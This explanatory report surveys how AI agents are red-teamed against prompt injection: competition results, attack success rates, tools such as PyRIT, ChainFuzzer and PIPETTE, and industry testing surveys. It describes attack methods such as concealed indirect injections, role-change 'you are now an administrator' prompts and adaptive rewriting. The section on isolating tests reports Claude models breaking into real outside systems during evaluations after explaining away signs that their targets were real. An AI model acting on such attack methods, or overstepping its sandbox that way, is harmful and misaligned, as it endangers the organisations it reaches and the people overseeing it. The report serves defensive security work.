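Two evaluators judged the attacks. The *tool judge* was a fixed check for whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The *prompt judge* scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether it hid the attack, and every score had to exceed 7. The team chose this cut-off from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. In 32 scenarios an attack had to satisfy both judges. Seven used only the tool judge, so concealment did not count, and two used only the prompt judge.

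### What the Arena's rates mean

The concealment rule makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the harmful action, and about 53% of those also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of the attempts that caused the harmful action also satisfied the prompt judge, so its published 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. These figures are approximate because some scenarios used only one judge. The higher rates are more relevant to a company that a visible leak would harm as much as a concealed one.

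The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants could read the agent's response to each attack and submit only the promising ones for judging. They submitted about 68,000 of the 272,000 attempts. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The published rates use attempts, which is reasonable, although any successful attack that a participant failed to recognise counts as a failure.

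Participants could also see the whole conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could watch which tools the agent had used. A real attacker, such as someone sending a hostile e-mail to the company assistant, would usually have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn.

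This is true of the attacker's information but not their skill, because the rates average over all participants, and a small number of them produced a large share of the successes. A skilled attacker with the same information would do better than the average. Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Anthropic's most resistant model still failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

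Several developers of the tested models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, helped design the competition. Gray Swan replaced the model names with random ones to keep participants from favouring or targeting a company. The ranking was fairly stable throughout, which makes it more believable than the exact rates. Unlike the AgentDojo results of 2024, the competition results did not suggest that more capable models were easier to attack. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scientific reasoning scores and attack success was weakly negative and could easily be chance (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). How a developer trained its models seemed to matter more than how capable they were.

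Gray Swan's team then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, succeeded against Opus. The team publicly released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model, so a company learns almost nothing if a leading commercial model resists them.

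### Results for newer models

The Arena tested models from 2025. Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes have since built a fixed benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. It replaced an earlier agent red-teaming benchmark on which Claude models already had near-perfect scores. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

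With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 on the same measure. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

These figures are not comparable with the Arena's, because the choice of attacks alone can change a model's results fivefold. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, where most attempts were failures by people experimenting, but 2.5% of the time when the team replayed attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

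Anthropic also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, attacks with a true success rate of 2.3% would still have a 5% chance of failing every time. The model ran inside Anthropic's own software during the test, so a company that connects Opus 5 to a browser in its own way may not get the same protection.

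Even these results lag behind current models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two newer models on 9 November. The Arena's ranking is also little help in judging other developers' current models, since attack success rates can change a great deal in a single generation. When the team replayed its attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

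### PyRIT and agents

A security team that tests agents with its prompt scanner, to avoid the effort of building a simulated workplace, may miss some of what the agents do. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance evaluated PyRIT for testing agents and found that it was good at writing attacks, carrying them on over several turns and recording the results. But PyRIT scores the text that comes back. It can't observe whether an agent actually used a tool, what the agent stored in its memory, or how several agents worked together.

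PyRIT can test whether the company assistant will accept powers it doesn't have by telling it that it is now an administrator and asking it to open a colleague's mailbox. If the assistant responds as if it were an administrator, PyRIT may record a success even though the mail server refused the request. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that roles and permissions in such a test exist only in the conversation.

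Some of the evaluation's suggested tests involve raising an agent's permissions inside PyRIT's testing environment, although its own overview says that PyRIT does not model authorisation. The evaluation also predates the changes in PyRIT 1.0. Its main recommendation, to connect PyRIT to a simulated environment or to the agent's own activity logs, still makes sense. A team would have to build that connection itself, but PyRIT would then supply the attacks, and the record of tool calls would show what they achieved.

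### Flaws that appear only when tools work in sequence

An agent asked to fix a bug might search the web for a patch, download a script, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let code from a stranger's web page run on the company's computer. The analyser ACaM maps such paths from the code alone. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also makes the agent follow them.

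ChainFuzzer first uses static analysis to find tools that pass their input to a dangerous operation. It works backwards from each one to find other tools that could supply the input, directly or through a shared file or database. A language model discards tool sequences that no sensible task would need. For each remaining sequence, ChainFuzzer writes a request meant to lead the agent through the tools in order. If the agent takes a different route, ChainFuzzer examines the record of tool calls and revises the request until the agent follows the sequence five times in a row. Finally, it adds a hostile input and checks whether that input reaches the dangerous operation.

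ChainFuzzer tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them. It found 365 distinct flaws in 19 of the agents, and 302 of the flaws (83%) required more than one tool. In a sample of 200 sequences, revising ChainFuzzer's first request raised the rate at which agents followed the intended route from 27% to 95%. Testing one agent took an average of 3.4 hours and about six million tokens.

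The risk these flaws pose to a company depends on where the hostile input comes from and how the agent is deployed. In 225 of them the hostile input came from the user, and only 140 could begin with outside content such as a web page. A malicious user is a serious threat to an online service with many customers, but a smaller one if the agent runs on an employee's own computer with no more access than the employee has.

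ChainFuzzer's requests also spell out the steps, so a confirmed flaw shows that the tools allow the sequence, but not how often an everyday request would lead to it. For command injection, which accounts for a third of the flaws, the check required only that the hostile input reach the operation that runs commands. Wu and colleagues examined 200 of the proposed sequences by hand and judged 183 entirely correct. This measures how well ChainFuzzer maps the connections between tools, not the precision of its final list.

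The experiments also show that a model's refusals can hide faulty tools. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, which often rejected openly hostile inputs. When ChainFuzzer did not vary rejected inputs, it found 132 flaws instead of 365. The other 233 remained, and a more persistent attacker or a switch to a more compliant model could expose them. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend putting the protection in the tools, for example by letting a download tool contact only approved addresses.

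### Isolating the test

A test that lets an agent act can do real damage if the test environment can reach real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, had treated the first three as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. The September account puts more of the blame on the models, which tended to explain away signs that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Neither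 Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed the open connection, and the earliest incident, from January, came to light only in August. Telling an agent that it is offline therefore doesn't replace checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs while it runs. Even with dummy mailboxes, the company assistant could send real emails during a test if the mail server can still deliver to real addresses.

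## What fixed attack sets miss

A simulated office records what an agent does under attack, but the result also depends on which attacks the testers use. The easiest option is a fixed attack set, a list written in advance and sent unchanged to every target. An adaptive attack changes according to how the target or its defence responds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". The attacker may know how the defence works and plan around it, or may revise each attempt after seeing the result of the last. A test advertised as adaptive may involve only one of these.

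Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences with near-zero measured failure rates mostly failed against adaptive attacks.

### Both kinds of attack on the same models

The gap also appears in more recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested whether attacks could get three Anthropic models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks put each request into six standard disguises, such as an encoding or a role-play. In the main adaptive method, an attacking model wrote several versions of a request, kept the most promising and rewrote them based on the target's replies. A third method rewrote each request once, as a persuasive argument, without feedback. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models classified it as harmful.

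| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The top row counts every disguise as an attempt, while the bottom row counts a whole search as one attempt, even though a search can send many prompts. Counting this way exaggerates the gap between the rows but doesn't fully explain it. The fixed disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if each success involved a different request, they would have worked on only 1.0% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for the search.

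A company that ran only the fixed set would have seen 17 successes in 46,956 attempts on Fable 5 and concluded that the model was almost immune. The search did better, usually succeeding within the first one or two rounds of rewriting.

The middle row suggests that fixed sets lack new arguments as well as feedback. Against Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewrite worked almost as well as a full search. Developers have had years to prepare their models for well-known disguises, but they can't anticipate every argument an attacking model might write. Franco also used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two targets, so Fable 5.1's higher rates may partly reflect a better attacker. Adaptive test results therefore go out of date as attacking models improve, even if the target stays the same.

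### The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in a public contest on Gray Swan's website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts across 44 simulated scenarios, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Direct attacks, which participants typed to the agent, succeeded 5.7% of the time, while indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time. When the goal was to make an agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

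These published percentages are successes divided by user sessions, and one session could include several attempts. They are therefore higher than the success rate per attempt, which was 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). The 27.1% doesn't mean that more than a quarter of the hidden messages worked.

The much lower rates for newer models in the previous section suggest that these scores are out of date. But the gap between direct and indirect attacks is still a good reason to test both. A company that tested its mail assistant only by typing into the chat window would have missed the indirect attacks, which succeeded more often.

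The organisers turned 4,700 of the best attacks into a fixed set. When the set was new, a single attempt made agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attempts the figure approached 100% for most models. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private, partly so that developers would not tune their models to known attacks.

A fixed attack set becomes less informative once models get near-perfect scores on it, as the Claude models did on an earlier agent benchmark. Such a score might mean that a model has become safer in general, or only that it has learned to resist the attacks in the set. Testers need new attacks to tell the difference.

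### What repeated attempts add up to

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even with a success rate of 0.5% per try, that chance is 4.9% after ten tries, about 39% after 100, and more than 99% after 1,000.

Real attempts are probably not independent, however. In published tests, the success rate usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the measured and predicted rates for several Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat and are for a model operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures are the benchmark results given earlier. The tests differed, so the rows are not a ranking.

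| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The most likely reason is that an average hides large differences between scenarios. Suppose an attack never works in 99 scenarios out of 100, and works half the time in the last one. Its average success rate is 0.5%. If every scenario had that rate, 100 tries in each would break about 39% of them, but here they break only 1%. A company whose assistant resembles the hundredth scenario is still at risk, because the attack will almost certainly succeed there within a few tries. Finding out which tasks are weak is therefore more useful than measuring the average precisely.

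Learning has the opposite effect. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model a limited number of tries against a target. In one version of the test, every try was independent, and in the other, the attacker could see the results of its earlier tries. The attacker succeeded more often when it could learn, especially with many tries. A stranger who e-mails a company usually can't see how the assistant handled the messages, so the formula probably overstates the danger from repeated copies of the same message. It may understate the danger from an employee who can watch the assistant respond.

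If all *n* independent attempts at an attack fail, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This estimate comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*, the success rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. By this rule, the true rate there could be as high as about 1.5%.

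But the rule is valid only for attacks and conditions like those tested. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, about 12 times the upper limit from the coding test. Similarly, 10,000 failed rewordings of one old trick would give an upper limit of 0.03% for that trick but provide almost no information about a new one.

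### Variety of technique and variety of wording

Developers often try to make an agent safer by collecting attacks that work on it and training it to resist them. He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection gives a better defence. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

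The team trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that were not used in training. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team chose tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model. The rates are therefore much higher than they would be on randomly chosen tasks.

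He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, making four setups in all. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of them, but the differences outside the main result were tiny. In those three other setups, the larger collection allowed 11 hijacked tasks against the smaller one's 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6. The study is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but much weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

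According to the team, this happened because the tools repeated themselves. A technique is a way of diverting an agent from its task, such as claiming that the user's request is already complete, and each technique can have thousands of wordings. Once an attack tool finds a technique that works, it gains little from searching for another. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these mostly measured differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. An agent trained on such a collection of attacks may become very good at resisting one technique but remain vulnerable to the rest.

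To test this explanation, the team had a language model describe how each attack worked, and grouped the descriptions into techniques. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its training.

PIPETTE, the team's own system, includes an attack tool that earns extra reward when a working attack uses a new technique. Its collection reached about 0.6. At 8,299 attacks, it was also the largest of the three, and it gave the best defence, with 8 of the 40 tasks hijacked in the main setup. So a large collection helps if its techniques vary. The collections also differed in other ways, including how the tools sampled their attacks, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

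PIPETTE's training method reduced hijacking further. With the full method, fixed attacks succeeded against two small models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 4 of the 40 hard tasks on the three models tested this way. These attackers used a small model with no instructions about the defence, so they were adaptive in only one of the two senses. A stronger or better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

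*AutoPI* (2026) similarly separates success rate from coverage, which it defines as the number of distinct ways an attacker can build a successful injection. A supplier can inflate the success rate without improving coverage. In the 2025 challenge, for example, a single template with only the harmful task changed made three Google models break the rules in 45% to 58% of scenarios. If a supplier says it has tested a product against thousands of successful attacks, a buyer should ask how many techniques those attacks use.

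### Automated search and human testers

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Examples of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Known attacks, and old flaws that return after an update | New techniques, and breaches of a company's own rules | $14 to $15 for the garak scans described earlier |
| Automated adaptive search | Weaknesses that take many tries or strange wording to expose | Harms that nobody has told it to look for | About 250 tries per task for He and colleagues; Franco abandoned one campaign because of its cost |
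| Human testers | New techniques, and harms that take judgement to recognise | Weaknesses that take hundreds of tedious tries to expose | $171,800 in prizes for the 2025 challenge |

The prizes in the 2025 challenge come to less than $3 per successful attack. That figure understates the cost of human testing because it leaves out the cost of running the models and the unpaid work of participants who won nothing.

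Comparisons of people with software have given mixed results. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attempts on a public website where users try to extract secrets from AI systems. Only 2% of the messages succeeded, but users solved 49% of the challenges they tried. They solved 69.5% when they used some automation and 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual ones averaged eight. One program revealed a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, by which time most people would have given up.

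Successful manual solutions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. But users chose their own methods, and they had little reason to write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes. Those who did write programs may also have been more skilled or more determined. More than half of the cases counted as automated included some manual work, so the study doesn't show that software alone does better than people. The study also came from Dreadnode, which sells automated red-teaming.

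Nasr and colleagues compared people and software on 29 scenarios. Together, the people broke all 29, while an automated search broke 69%. However, this compared up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Three people attempted every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people with different ideas, which a company with one or two testers would not have.

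By July 2026, software had outperformed human attackers on at least one test. Wallace and colleagues tried GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to attack other models, on scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and it succeeded in far more of them than the human contestants had. Few organisations could build such a tool, because training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of the same type.

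GPT-Red's training also needed checks to reject attacks that no real outsider could carry out, such as ones that altered parts of the system an outsider can't access. Without these checks, an automated attacker can score well with unrealistic attacks. Anyone running a similar search on their own assistant would need to check the results for such attacks.

People and automated tools also tend to find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss unnatural-looking inputs that automated methods discover. But people invented some techniques that automated tools had not produced on their own, such as spreading an attack over a conversation, and these often worked on many models. This difference may be shrinking, since Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red devises new and intricate strategies.

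### What human judgement adds

A fixed attack set can measure only the harms its creators had in mind. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore treat benchmarking and red-teaming as different activities. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, while red-teamers can look for harms that nobody has defined yet. For example, Microsoft's team wondered whether a persuasive model could run a telephone scam, so they connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration.

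In another test, a model that reads text and images usually refused harmful requests when the testers typed them, but often complied when they put the instructions in a picture. A longer list of typed prompts would not have revealed this, because someone had to think of changing the form of the input.

People are also better at judging some of the answers. Evaluators based on language models make mistakes even on routine material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team sometimes had to consult experts. Testing in other languages requires cultural knowledge as well as a translated list of English prompts, because what counts as harmful varies with politics and culture. The team did find that a Microsoft model's refusals carried over surprisingly well from its English safety training when they tested it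 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English.

Some judgements depend on empathy. The team held long conversations in which testers played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves, and worked with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts on guidelines for assessing the replies. The company assistant could face a milder case when an employee asks about leave after a death in the family. It might quote the policy correctly but insensitively, and an evaluator that checks only for leaks and forbidden content would pass the reply.

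Automation is better at repetitive work. It can try many combinations of attacks and repeat a prompt often enough to estimate how frequently a failure occurs. Testers often combine it with manual work. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times, then labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Manual work can be slow and unpleasant, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers who see a lot of disturbing material need ways to step back from it and mental health support.

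Skilled testers may also be getting harder to find. In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, chief executive Matt Fredrikson says the best performer on the company's original website was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Models have become much more robust since 2024, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than attacking a chatbot. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, although the website's community still has about 15,000 members. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes.

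No amount of testing makes a system unbreakable. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, through repeated rounds of testing and repair. For the company assistant, this could mean running a fixed set of attacks after every change and an adaptive search before each major release. Human testers could then concentrate on payroll, payments and other areas where a failure would cost most. The company should add any new attack they find to the fixed set, so that it notices if the flaw comes back. It should also repeat the search after each repair, since a repair that blocks one attack may not block a similar one.

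## How much of their AI organisations test, and what testers find

Few companies publish details of how they test their AI, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and from firms that sell penetration tests. Surveys can show whether organisations say they test. The testing firms' records show what testers found in systems that customers paid them to attack, and sometimes whether the customers fixed the flaws. Press coverage often confuses whether organisations test with what testers find or whether customers fix it, and one of the most alarming figures about untested AI comes from such a mistake.

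### Early studies

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about protecting their machine-learning systems from attack. They spoke to a developer and a security specialist at each one, though in some small organisations these were the same person. According to the paper's results section, 22 organisations lacked the right tools, three had them, and three government organisations did not give a satisfactory answer. The introduction says 25 of the 28 lacked the tools, but it may have included the three government organisations in that count. The results section's figures are therefore safer to use.

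The interviews also suggest why. Only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow had already been tested against such attacks. The sample was small and included ten cybersecurity organisations, which should be better prepared than most.

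Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) had seen somebody get around an AI system or workflow, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of the five cases involved altered inputs and two poisoned training data. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who felt threatened by automation had sabotaged the data they were labelling. Two of the altered-input cases concerned self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate. The other 19 reports described data breaches or ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, or were too vague to classify.

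Neither study measured how many organisations test their AI. The Microsoft team asked about tools for securing AI, and Grosse and colleagues counted general precautions such as documentation and incident response plans. Both studies were done before assistants that read email and use tools became widespread.

### Surveys from 2026

More recent surveys address the question more directly. SC Media's *Security risk assessments for AI tools nearly double* summarises one by the World Economic Forum. Pentera (2026), a security-testing company, commissioned a survey of 300 senior security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. HackerOne (2026), which connects companies with outside security researchers, surveyed just over 300 security leaders in six countries, all at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million. Business Wire (2026) carried the results of a January survey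 by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked about AI for the first time in its annual cyber security survey, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Formally testing at least 61% of their AI systems | 66% |
| World Economic Forum | Assessing the security risks of their AI tools | 64% |
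| Pentera | Directing penetration testers at their AI | 52% |
| Cobalt | Regular security assessments of AI | One-third |
| DSIT | Practices to manage AI's security risks, among businesses using or considering AI | 24% |

The shares vary so much partly because the questions differ. An assessment can be a questionnaire that a supplier fills in, so a company could truthfully say it had assessed its mail assistant without sending it any hostile e-mails. A penetration test involves real attacks, but the testers might attack only the web page around the assistant. None of these figures shows how many organisations test whether their AI follows instructions from strangers.

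The World Economic Forum's figure nearly doubled in a year. This is good evidence that companies are paying more attention to AI security, but weaker evidence that they test much more, because the figure covers any kind of assessment.

Every company in Pentera's survey used AI, but only 11% had security tools designed for it, while 75% relied on ordinary tools for protecting computers, cloud services and applications, and 64% were evaluating specialised tools. Half the respondents named a lack of expertise as one of their two biggest obstacles to securing AI, 30% named unclear testing methods, and only 17% named a lack of money. In addition, 44% said their insurer required proof of a penetration test that covered AI.

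Some of the answers contradict each other. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 75% said they used ordinary tools to protect their AI, while 33% said they had no technical controls for AI at all. These figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents must have given both answers.

The testing figures are also hard to reconcile. Of the respondents, 52% had penetration testers attack their AI, but 68% included prompt injection in their red-teaming or similar work, and only 4% had added no AI-related scenarios. Some companies may test prompt injection outside their penetration tests. Or only the 52% may have answered the question about scenarios, in which case about 35% of all respondents test prompt injection. The most common scenario, at 72%, was phishing written by AI, which uses AI to test employees and is an example of how testing with AI gets confused with testing AI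 itself.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) does not promote a product, but its industry survey covered only 12 professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference and through a university's alumni network. Five had come across security flaws in machine-learning projects. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. The survey, which the team treats as exploratory, can't show how common testing is.

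### The 89% figure and the 28-point gap

HackerOne found that, at organisations that test 60% or less of their AI systems, 89% of security leaders reported an attack on their AI, or a vulnerability in it, during the past year. A day after HackerOne's announcement, IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (March 2026) mistakenly reported that 89% of organisations lacked comprehensive testing for AI systems. The announcement's headline includes the words "89% of Organizations that Lack Testing", which are easy to misread this way.

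The two versions are also hard to reconcile. Two-thirds of the respondents formally test at least 61% of their systems, so 89% could lack comprehensive testing only if "comprehensive" meant something much stricter. IT Brief New Zealand doesn't define the term.

HackerOne calculated its headline measure, a 28-point "AI Security Gap", by subtracting the 66% of organisations that test most of their AI systems from the 94% that operate more AI systems than a year ago. The difference has no clear meaning because the two percentages measure different things. If only 70% of the organisations had added AI systems and their testing had stayed the same, the gap would have been four points, although just as many organisations would have left much of their AI untested.

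The web page for HackerOne's full report, *The Expanding AI Attack Surface*, gives a simpler figure, putting more than a third of respondents in the gap, which it defines as testing 60% or less of their AI. This follows from the 66% who test more, which leaves 34%.

Even that figure depends on respondents knowing how many AI systems they have. Only 55% of HackerOne's respondents said they fully tracked unapproved AI use by staff, and none of Pentera's claimed to know about all of their AI. A company that has approved five AI systems and tests four would report 80% coverage. If employees had connected another five without telling anyone, the true figure would be 40%.

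### Official statistics

The UK has the nearest thing to official statistics on AI testing, but they cover security practices in general, and the AI results include no figure for testing. In the 2025/2026 survey of 2,112 businesses, designed to represent the whole country, 21% had adopted some AI tools and another 10% were adopting AI or actively considering it. Of these two groups together, 24% had practices or processes to manage AI's security risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

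Most British businesses are tiny, and 45% of them considered AI irrelevant to their work. Among large businesses, 45% had adopted AI tools, compared with every company in Pentera's sample. The figures from Pentera's and HackerOne's commercial surveys therefore describe big organisations and don't represent the average employer.

An earlier government survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), covered 350 businesses, 239 of which were already using AI. Of those 239, 40% had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. Businesses that had such practices, or intended to, most often mentioned firewalls for AI (27%) and keeping personal data from third parties (19%), while 29% didn't know what their practices were or would be. Testing was not among the practices listed in the results.

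The 40% in 2024 and the 24% in the later survey can't be compared directly, so the fall doesn't show that businesses became more careless. The 24% includes businesses that were only considering AI, while the 40% covers only those already using it. The 2024 sample also included unusually many medium and large businesses, and DSIT warns that it does not represent businesses as a whole.

### What penetration testers find

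Testing firms' records have an advantage over surveys because they are based on flaws testers found rather than on executives' memories. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses the largest set of these records, from more than 16,500 penetration tests that Cobalt ran at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI applications as high-risk, compared with 12% of findings overall.

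CyberCX (2026), an Australian security company owned by Accenture, reports that half of its penetration tests of AI applications produced at least one severe finding. It calls a finding severe if an attacker who had discovered the flaw first could have hacked the organisation. According to Shadow AI Watch, the figure for CyberCX's web application tests was 26%. Tests that tried to trick employees produced severe findings more often than the AI application tests did, at 77%.

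Cobalt reports the percentage of findings that are high-risk, while CyberCX reports the percentage of tests that find at least one high-risk flaw. Suppose a firm carries out 100 AI tests and 100 web tests, and in each group 50 of the tests find a total of 100 high-risk flaws. The AI tests produce 300 findings overall and the web tests produce 800, because testers have a long list of minor web faults to check for. AI looks much worse by Cobalt's measure, with 33% of findings high-risk against 12.5% for web, but the two are equal by CyberCX's, at 50%. Cobalt's comparison could therefore partly reflect a shortage of minor AI findings. CyberCX's measure avoids that problem, but a bigger application or a longer test can raise its percentage by giving testers more chances to find something severe.

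Testing companies also differ in what they count as a finding. CyberCX recorded about nine findings per engagement, while BreachLock recorded 531,770 from 4,970 tests, or about 107 per test (Lagonsin, 2026, *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks*). BreachLock also names AI applications among the main areas of exposure, but percentages of its findings are hardly comparable with percentages of CyberCX's.

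Cobalt's and CyberCX's results still point in the same direction despite different measures and largely different customers, so serious flaws are probably more common in the AI applications they test than in ordinary ones. One possible reason is that many web applications have been through several rounds of testing and repair, whereas an AI application may be having its first test. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) rejects this explanation because the ratio of 32% to 12% has held for two years. But customers keep launching new AI applications, so a steady supply of first tests could also keep the ratio steady. Comparing the first test of each AI application with the first test of each web application would help to show whether the explanation is right.

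A severe finding in an AI application can be a conventional software flaw. Cobalt points out that an application with a language model can still be vulnerable to SQL injection. Cobalt's breakdown of AI findings gives some idea of the mix of AI and conventional flaws.

| Type of flaw | Share of AI findings | Share of these rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Unsafe handling of model output | 10.2% | 24.4% |
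| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% |

These types account for less than 60% of the findings. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 400 AI findings, including 16 about excessive agency and two in the bottom row. If so, the 50% in the bottom row means that one of two findings was severe, and 16 findings would be too few to show whether excessive agency is more severe than prompt injection.

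The frequencies depend on what testers look for as well as which flaws exist. Unsafe handling of output is the second most common type in this table, but it ranks tenth on OWASP's 2026 list. It resembles familiar web flaws, so testers trained on websites may be particularly good at spotting it. Severity ratings also depend on judgement. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave quite different scores to the same well-documented flaw, EchoLeak.

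### What gets fixed

Cobalt's customers fix a smaller share of the serious flaws in AI applications than in anything else Cobalt tests. They had resolved 38% of high-risk AI findings in the 2026 report, up from 21% a year earlier. The figure for application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to exchange data, was 77.3%.

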